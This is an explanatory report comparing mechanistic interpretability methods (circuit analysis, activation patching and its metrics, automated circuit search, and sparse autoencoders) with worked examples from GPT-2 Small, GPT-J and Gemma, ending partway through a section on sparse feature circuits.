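# Why circuit analysis, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs explain the same language model differently

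## What the methods try to explain, and how an explanation is tested

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concluded that the language model GPT-J adds two numbers by a single procedure, representing each number as a point on a helix and combining the two by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face. An earlier study of the same model, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found a large collection of simple rules instead of a single procedure, with each rule favouring some range or pattern of answers.

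Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the inner workings of a neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers choose how a model learns, but training adjusts its billions of numerical weights automatically, and people have to work out afterwards what those weights compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

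Three families of methods are meant to narrow that gap. Circuit analysis identifies a small subgraph of the model's computation, called a circuit, that carries out one task. Sparse dictionary learning trains a second network to rewrite the model's internal states as combinations of a few learned features, each ideally representing one concept. An attribution graph traces a single output back through a simplified copy of the model. All three share basic assumptions about what a model consists of and rely on closely related experiments. Some of their disagreements originate in these assumptions and experiments.

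### The parts of a transformer

The models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). The model then computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

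Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. If r stands for the residual stream, a for the output of the attention heads and m for the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then layer i performs

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

starting from r(0), the vector for the token itself. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: a layer reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by addition, and whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. A component in layer 3 can therefore affect one in layer 20 directly. GPT-J has 448 attention heads and 28 MLP layers, which allows more than 100,000 possible links between an earlier component and a later one.

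Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes

W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j,

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the weight that the head puts on position j, and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices. The weights A settle where the information comes from, and the two matrices settle what the head copies. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so an analyst can take out one and leave its neighbours as they were. Most of the difficulty sits in A, which depends on the input in a nonlinear way.

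An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It maps the vector from the stream to a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the width of the stream. We can write its output as the sum m = Σ_n h_n v_n, where h_n is the n-th entry of the long vector after the nonlinearity and v_n is the fixed direction that this entry adds to the stream.

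The entry h_n is a neuron in the strict sense. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it an MLP activation. Other papers use "neuron" much more loosely. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the term to any single entry of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it.

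A result about "neurons" in one sense tells us little about "neurons" in the other. In a standard MLP the nonlinearity acts on each h_n separately, which gives those coordinates a special status, called a privileged basis. No such step fixes the coordinates of the residual stream or of the MLP's output. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so in theory a single coordinate there has no reason to mean anything. In practice, the coordinates of the stream are somewhat special, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to the Adam optimizer, because it rescales each dimension separately during training. Arora and colleagues found that, on subject-verb agreement, circuits of MLP activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

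### Superposition and the doubt about neurons

Neurons would be convenient units of explanation if each one stood for one thing. Some nearly do, such as one that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, which activates strongly on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

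The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed on very small networks. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

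Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, taking the dot product with each direction gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero removes the error. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature is read at half strength. Sparsity makes this second case rare. If the first feature's direction lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate is 1 when only the first feature is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is. Somebody who studied that coordinate alone would call it polysemantic, because it changes with all three features.

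*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger hypothetical one in which every neuron has a single concept. On that view the right units are directions, and the reason to learn a dictionary is to find them, since the architecture does not mark them. It is less certain how far this view holds in real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition as likely to carry over from toy networks to real ones, but is much less certain about the geometry found in the toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons may also still be useful units, since a task may depend on a modest number of them even when each also does other work.

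### Interventions

An activation can carry information that the model never uses. To test whether a part of the model matters, researchers overwrite its activation during a run, let the rest of the computation continue, and check whether the output changes. This is called ablation, and the result depends on the replacement value.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, replaces an activation with zero. But the activation may never be zero in normal operation, in which case the later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some dataset. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over all their arithmetic prompts, separately for each token position. Their experiment would miss a component that only signals that the prompt is arithmetic, because the average preserves that signal.

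Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with the value it takes on another chosen input. Mueller and colleagues prefer it because the model actually produces such values. However, the choice of the second input affects what the experiment tests. In one much-studied task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the counterfactual replaces one of the names with a random name, the experiment isolates how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a narrower question than how it produces a name at all. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that the choice of ablation can change which circuit a search returns for the same model and task.

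Activation patching is the experiment built on counterfactual values, and *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores its activations. The model completes a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation, at one layer and one position, with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change in this context. If the answer doesn't change, the information that matters was elsewhere. The technique is also called causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

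The swap can also go the other way, with an activation from the Colosseum run placed in the Eiffel Tower run. This is called noising, and it tests whether the part is necessary, while the first version, denoising, tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads each carry the name of the city and the model needs only one of them. Noising either head alone changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, though denoising shows that each is sufficient. If the model needs both heads at once, each looks necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

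Patching needs a separate run for every part, which becomes slow with 100,000 links. Attribution patching instead estimates each part's effect from the model's gradient. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This covers every part at once, but the estimate is sometimes far from the true value.

All these experiments measure the output as a single number, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. After "The parents", for example, it is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The difference is also the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so a score of 4.0 means that "are" is about 55 times as likely as "is", and a score of 0.5 means that it is less than twice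 as likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead use "logit difference" for the rise in the correct answer's own logit when they patch, and Nikankin and colleagues score their circuits by the correct answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit.

### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

A candidate circuit C splits the model M into the parts inside C and everything else. Write m(M) for the score of the intact model, m(C) for the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M∖C) for the score with the circuit itself ablated, and m(∅) for the score with every part ablated. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, average each score over a dataset and then compute two ratios:

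faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose that the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.5, and the model without the circuit 1.2. Then faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 3.0 / 3.5 = 0.86, and circuit completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.20. The ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The second name is easy to misread, because a lower number means a more complete circuit: here a fifth of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so the search has missed something. (Attribution graphs have a completeness score of their own, which measures something else.)

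The two ratios need not add up to 1. If a model has two redundant routes to the answer, a circuit containing only one of them could have both faithfulness and completeness near 1. Reporting only faithfulness would hide the second route.

Faithfulness has other limitations. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely. Mueller and colleagues therefore separate the search for helpful components from the search for all components that have an effect. Faithfulness is also a ratio of averages. Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the fully ablated model scores 0 on both. A circuit that scores 8 on one prompt and 0 on the other gets a perfect faithfulness of 1, though it matches the full model on neither.

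Tests of a circuit also differ in which links they keep. A circuit often consists of particular links, but many studies keep every outgoing link of any component that has one link in the circuit. Makou and colleagues compared this lenient test with a strict one, which keeps only the circuit's own links, on a copying task in five Pythia models. The lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

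A high faithfulness score, even under a strict test, does not establish what a circuit computes. Nikankin and colleagues reported an average faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuits. In these circuits, a few heads carry the operands to the last position and later MLP layers produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe much the same broad layout. The two teams disagree about what happens inside those MLP layers, and faithfulness scores cannot resolve that disagreement.

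### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction addresses that further question. The researcher writes an algorithm with named variables, proposes which part of the network corresponds to one of them, and checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. If the effects agree across many inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that behaves the same way under intervention.

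Mueller and colleagues use the schoolbook method of addition as an example. The algorithm splits each number into tens and ones, and sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more, and to 0 otherwise. (They write "greater than 10", which would get 5 + 5 wrong.) The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the ones sum, and the digits before it are the sum of the two tens digits and the carry. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25, which gives 42, and 0 for 30 + 47.

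In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to its value from 30 + 47, which is 0, so the algorithm gives 32. The researcher then runs the network on "17+25=" and replaces only the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from "30+47=". If the network also answers 32, the proposal has passed one test. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap missed the carry, and 77 would mean that it copied the whole other sum. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

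How much this kind of test shows depends heavily on which pairs of sums are used. Another of the benchmark's examples replaces the carry in 17 + 75 with the carry from 11 + 71, and the algorithm then gives 82. Because 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, a swap of the entire vector could pass this test without isolating any carry.

The schoolbook method did badly as an explanation. Llama-3.1 8B answers 96% of the additions correctly, but the best alignment that Mueller and colleagues found for the carry was 65% accurate, and the results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Because of how the pairs were designed, a swap with no effect would still agree with the algorithm about a quarter of the time. These models may have no carry variable, but Mueller and colleagues also allow that they may represent the carry in a nonlinear form that the methods could not isolate. A failed test is therefore evidence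 against the pair of algorithm and location more than against the algorithm alone.

These tests mostly cover inputs that the model answers correctly. Mueller and colleagues drop the inputs that the model gets wrong before they measure interchange intervention accuracy, and both papers on GPT-J do the same in their patching experiments. GPT-J correctly adds two numbers below 100 in 80.5% of cases, so these experiments leave its behaviour on the other 19.5% unexplained.

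Attribution graphs add one more step between the explanation and the model. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) computes them on a replacement model, in which transcoders (sparse networks trained to imitate the MLP layers) replace those layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it on that model. The table compares this approach with the other two.

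| | Circuit analysis | Sparse dictionary learning | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The model's own components: attention heads, MLP layers, sometimes single MLP activations | Learned features, i.e. directions in activation space | Transcoder features active on the prompt, plus error nodes for what the transcoders fail to rebuild |
| Range of inputs | A set of prompts for one task | A broad body of text for learning the features; any input afterwards | Usually one prompt |
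| What a link means | A later component reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream | The dictionary itself has no links; a circuit built on it adds estimated effects between features | The linear effect of one feature on another or on the output, with attention weights held fixed |
| What researchers test | Whether the task survives in the original model when they ablate everything else, and fails when they ablate the circuit | Whether a few features rebuild the activation, and whether changing a feature changes the output as its label predicts | Whether suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model has the effect that the graph predicts |

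## Circuit analysis: explaining a task by the model's own components

Circuit analysis takes its measurements on the original model. A circuit is made of the heads and MLP layers that training produced, so the explanation doesn't depend on a second network. Researchers include a link in the circuit because altering it changed the output. Defenders of the method also expect to learn general lessons from narrow tasks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) compares this work to the study of model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely reveals things that hold for others. The method assumes that a language model carries out a capability through a small subnetwork, an assumption that *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) calls the circuit hypothesis.

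*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most circuit studies follow. The researcher picks a behaviour, writes prompts that bring it out and counterfactual prompts that don't, and chooses a metric for it. Next, the researcher represents the model as a graph whose nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or finer parts such as a head's output at one token position. The researcher then runs a long series of patching experiments to remove the parts that the behaviour doesn't depend on. It remains to work out what each remaining part does and to test whether together they are enough to produce the behaviour.

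### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), their name for the task described earlier in which Mary and John go to the store, John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences, and the logit difference averages 3.56 overall. They also made counterfactual sentences by replacing the original names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice and no single answer is right. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over the counterfactual sentences, taken separately for each template to preserve the grammar.

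Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Ordinary activation patching does not show whether a head affects the logits directly or through another head, so they introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths to a later component. By patching the direct paths to the logits, they identified three heads, which they called name movers, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0). On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether the heads also copy the name, they passed the residual stream at various names through each head's matrices and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

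Patching the paths into the name movers' queries (the vectors that help to set where a head attends) led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, with S for "subject". These heads attend from the last position to the second "John" and steer the name movers toward "Mary" by lowering their attention to "John". They use two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect.

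The position signal comes from heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one, where previous token heads have written information about "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with values from sentences with a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Values from sentences with other names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore seem to pass on the position of the first "John" more than the name itself.

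In outline, the circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. It also includes negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, and eight backup name movers, which bring the total to 26 heads. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over.

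On its own, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. (This is a plain ratio, without the correction for a fully ablated model in the formula given earlier.) But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so Wang and colleagues added a harder test, which they call completeness: if the same heads are removed from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still have similar scores. This differs from the circuit completeness ratio defined above. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But the original paper also reports that when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, close to the full model's original score of 3.56.

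If the model lowers the probability of whichever name occurs twice, as the explanation claims, then repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 Small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

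### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts from the full graph and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node, it takes the incoming links one at a time, replaces the link's value with its value on the counterfactual prompt, and runs the model. It then computes the KL divergence between the new output and the full model's. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the link. For example, with a threshold of 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.200, ACDC removes a link if the divergence rises to 0.204 but keeps it if the divergence rises to 0.230.

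On the greater-than task, where the model must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 links in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC makes each comparison on the already pruned graph, so small losses can add up, and in one experiment the visiting order changed the result. The algorithm also tends to miss the negative name movers. If the measure is the logit difference, removing a head that lowers it looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

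Testing 32,000 links one by one is slow even in a small model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, say that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of nodes, which overstates it: ACDC tests each link once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of links. Their alternative, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every link with the gradient estimate described earlier:

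score(e) = | (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e |

Here e_clean and e_corr are what link e carries on the original and the counterfactual prompt, and L is the measure of the behaviour. EAP averages the scores over many prompt pairs and keeps the k links with the highest scores. L cannot be the KL divergence from the full model, because that is at its minimum of zero before any link is changed, so its gradient is zero and every link would score zero.

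A gradient taken at one point can give a wrong estimate when the output changes nonlinearly. Suppose that moving a link's value a fraction λ of the way to its counterfactual value changes the score to 4(1 − λ)². The full replacement lowers the score by 4, but the slope at λ = 0 is −8, so EAP would estimate a fall of 8. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two values. At λ = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, the slopes are −7, −5, −3 and −1. Their mean is −4, which matches the actual change. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, attributes this refinement to Hanna and colleagues, who used it to obtain more faithful circuits. One version changes the model's input step by step and recomputes all later activations. Another changes the internal activations directly, layer by layer, which takes more passes through the model.

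Even exact scores for single links could mislead, because links interact. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, consider two links that feed the same component. If replacing them changes the component's input by small vectors Δ₁ and Δ₂, the effect of replacing both differs from the sum of the separate effects by about Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that input. Ranking links by their separate scores ignores this term.

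Learned masks account for it by choosing all the parts together. Each component or link gets a gate z between 0 and 1, and passes on z times its original value plus (1 − z) times its counterfactual value. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates at once, keeping the output close to the full model's while closing as many gates as possible. Each gate is then rounded to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, and compared it with ACDC. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later method, Edge Pruning, scaled to the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama-13B. The risk is that the optimisation creates a circuit that wasn't already in the model. When Conmy and colleagues tried the methods on networks with reset weights, Subnetwork Probing still had some success in matching the output.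 They took this as a sign that it is somewhat more prone than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

Yin and colleagues do without interventions and gradients altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on a set of prompts, stores the activations, and then tries to predict each activation from earlier ones:

x_j ≈ Σ_i A_ij x_i

The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients A_ij. The penalty drives most of them to exactly zero, and the links with nonzero coefficients form the circuit. Like the other methods in this section, this method produces one circuit for the whole task.

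Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 cases from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known by construction. It got 3.16 links wrong on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missed links. It took about 16 seconds per case, while EAP-IG took 49 and EAP took 34.

CircuitLasso lacks the causal evidence that made circuit analysis attractive, because two activations can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. When Yin and colleagues applied it to learned features in GPT-2 Small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", which they attributed to words that often occur together in text. They later tested their feature circuits by ablation and got results similar to those of a method based on interventions, but they warn against reading the coefficients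 as exact causal effects. CircuitLasso looks most useful for finding, with little compute, candidate links to check with patching experiments.

| Method | How it selects the circuit | What it costs in model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching by hand | The researcher traces effects back from the output, one group at a time | One patched run per head for each target, repeated at every stage |
| ACDC | Removes a link if the output barely changes | About one run per link, or 32,000 in GPT-2 Small, each over the whole prompt set |
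| EAP | Keeps the links with the highest gradient scores | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair |
| EAP-IG | The same, with gradients averaged over several points | A forward and a backward pass at every point, plus the runs that supply the activations |
| Learned masks | Trains all gates together | A forward and a backward pass at every training step |
| CircuitLasso | Keeps the nonzero coefficients of a sparse regression | One forward pass per prompt, then a regression that does not use the model |

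Yin and colleagues count only two forward passes and one backward pass for EAP-IG, the same as for EAP. That count seems to leave out the extra points EAP-IG evaluates, and EAP-IG took longer than EAP in their timings.

### What the analyst decides in advance

These searches can't reveal anything about a behaviour that nobody thought to study. The prompts also limit what a circuit explains. The IOI dataset of Conmy and colleagues, for instance, has only eight objects that one person can give another. When Wang and colleagues repeated the correct name, the S-inhibition heads also attended to its second occurrence, which their account of the circuit did not cover.

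Because the counterfactual sentences also contain names, chosen at random, the circuit explains little about why GPT-2 Small prefers "Mary" to "the". But the model gives the right name only 49% of the probability on average, so other words matter too.

A circuit's explanation also depends on the choice of units. An S-inhibition head is a single node in the circuit, but these heads carry two signals, which Wang and colleagues could separate only with further experiments on specially altered sentences. They also left the MLP layers out of their analysis. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task, so the MLP layers contribute something that the circuit does not describe. The graph can be made finer, down to single MLP activations, but a finer graph has far more links to test, and it helps only if the smaller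 units are easier to understand than the heads and layers they replace.

### Strict tests and what followed

Shi and colleagues turned the circuit hypothesis into three statistical tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often, which in their experiments meant that the circuit should win on 40% to 60% of prompts. Independence requires that the model's score after the circuit is ablated have no statistical relation to the full model's score. Minimality requires every link in the circuit to matter more than links added at random.

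The tests covered six published circuits. Two belonged to transformers compiled from a known program, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Of these, the circuit for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three.

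The equivalence test counts how often the circuit and the model outscore each other, but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail. Failing is therefore weak evidence against a circuit that is only said to recover most of a behaviour. The minimality failures are stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the links of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had checked that each head in the IOI circuit mattered, but not each link. Passes on the equivalence and independence tests also call for some caution, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

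They also ran less strict tests against random subgraphs, and the published circuits did well. The IOI circuit, which has about 1,000 links (about 3% of the total), was more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's links. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating a random subgraph of the same size. The circuits are therefore not arbitrary, though they are incomplete and could be smaller.

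uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They paired 1,000 task prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts in every combination and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model for each of the million pairs. For the IOI circuit the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's first choice was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

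These numbers depend heavily on how the sentences are paired. The original experiments kept the object and the place the same in both sentences, while here they could differ. With the original pairing, the IOI average drops from 5.15 to 0.59. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues claimed only to explain the difference between two names, so an answer of "them" does not contradict their claim. But even with the original pairing, the worst case was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and in the ten worst cases the circuit failed at the task it is supposed to explain, confidently repeating the subject or producing a name from the counterfactual sentence. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its first choice matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

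Conmy and colleagues, like Syed and colleagues, graded automated searches mainly by how well they recovered circuits found by hand, though both teams acknowledged that those circuits were imperfect. A search that left out the superfluous fifth of the IOI circuit would have scored lower. Newer work makes more use of models with known circuits. To build most of the InterpBench models, researchers write a small program, compile it into transformer weights, and then train a new transformer that keeps the same circuit but has more natural-looking weights. Tan and colleagues train a neural network on such models to recognise the links in new circuits.

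For ordinary models, Makou and colleagues recommend the strict version of the link test described earlier. They also test a circuit found on one kind of input with other kinds, and repeat the search several times to see which links appear in most runs, since one task can have several circuits that work. These checks would expose a circuit that depends on a lenient test or a chance selection of prompts, but they cannot show that a circuit is the correct one. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

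## Sparse dictionary learning: explaining activations by learned features

Researchers who train sparse dictionaries object to the units of circuit analysis and to its need for a task chosen in advance. If the superposition hypothesis is right, even a fine-grained breakdown into heads and neurons will not separate the model's concepts, so researchers have to learn the units from the model's activations. This learning needs no labels or task, so it can also find concepts that nobody thought to test for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how the field evaluates the method, but credits early dictionaries for small transformers with finding features for DNA sequences and legal terms.

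Sparse dictionary learning grew out of decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note, and the mathematics of that field gives some reason to hope that the method can recover a model's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of recovering features from a vector with fewer dimensions than features. A single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Sparse optimisation, which looks for a combination of few features that fits the vector, can succeed with a number that grows only linearly, up to a logarithmic factor. In a trained model, though, the feature directions are also unknown, so they have to be learned as part of the dictionary.

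### Rebuilding an activation

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on activations from a single place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. For an activation x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j z_j d_j

The first line is the encoder, which gives every feature a strength z_j of zero or more. The second is the decoder, which adds up the features' directions d_j (the columns of a matrix W_dec), each multiplied by its strength. There are many more features than dimensions: Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for Gemma-2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. In the standard version, training minimises

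L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

averaged over a large body of text. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction and the second puts a price on activity. Without some such pressure, a dictionary this large could simply copy x.

The function σ decides which features are active. Suppose that four features receive the scores 2.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5 before σ is applied.

| Rule | What it keeps | Strengths in the example |
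|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive score | 2.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | The k highest scores, if they are positive | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 0.3, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2 | Every score above the feature's own learned threshold, unchanged | 2.0, 0, 0.1, 0 |

ReLU relies on the penalty to keep most features off, but the penalty also makes the active features too weak. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 should have strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. TopK fixes the maximum number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, which lets some tokens use more features than others.

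Here is a small example of a reconstruction. At the token "Paris", let the activation be x = (1.6, 1.7, 0.3). The dictionary has a feature for cities with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and one for France with direction (0, 1, 0). The encoder weights are (1.25, 0, 0) for the first and (−0.75, 1, 0) for the second, and all biases are zero. The city feature then has strength 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.0 and the France feature has −0.75 × 1.6 + 1.7 = 0.5. (The negative weight corrects for the overlap between the two directions. A plain dot product would put France at 1.7.) If all other features are off, the decoder returns

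2.0 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.6, 1.7, 0)

and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.3). The remainder has 0.09 of the activation's squared length of 5.54, or 1.6%. Over a whole dataset, researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations.

### What a list of features explains

The result for one token is a short list of labelled features with their strengths, such as "cities, 2.0; France, 0.5". This list describes what the model represents at one layer and one position. It does not show how earlier layers arrived at "France" or whether any later layer uses it. Even two SAEs, one on an MLP layer's input and one on its output, do not show how the model arrived at "France". Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that standard training does not encourage an output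 feature to depend on only a few input features, so the links between the two short lists can still be dense.

After the features are learned, researchers use a language model to label them, because nobody can read through the examples for 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and had GPT-4o-mini briefly describe what they share. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini this description and 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it predict which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

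This kind of test is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label, which tests whether the label identifies where in the passage the feature is active. Simulation is the oldest of the three and takes the most computation. A language model predicts the feature's strength at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Some groups now train models to write labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used 10,000 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B for each training run and tested the resulting model on 100 other features.

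All three scores measure how well a description predicts a feature's activity, so a feature can have an excellent label even if the model doesn't use it. Labels can also be odd. In one dictionary for Pythia-6.9B, a feature's strongest examples all have "Security" as the active token, but its label also covers "oz" as an abbreviation for ounces.

### Features as nodes in a circuit

One way to get from representation to computation is to run a circuit search on features instead of heads and MLP layers. Farnik and colleagues credit this step to Marks and colleagues, who introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024. The researcher needs SAEs at several places in the model, and at each place writes the activation as an exact sum:

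x = b_dec + Σ_j z_j d_j + ε

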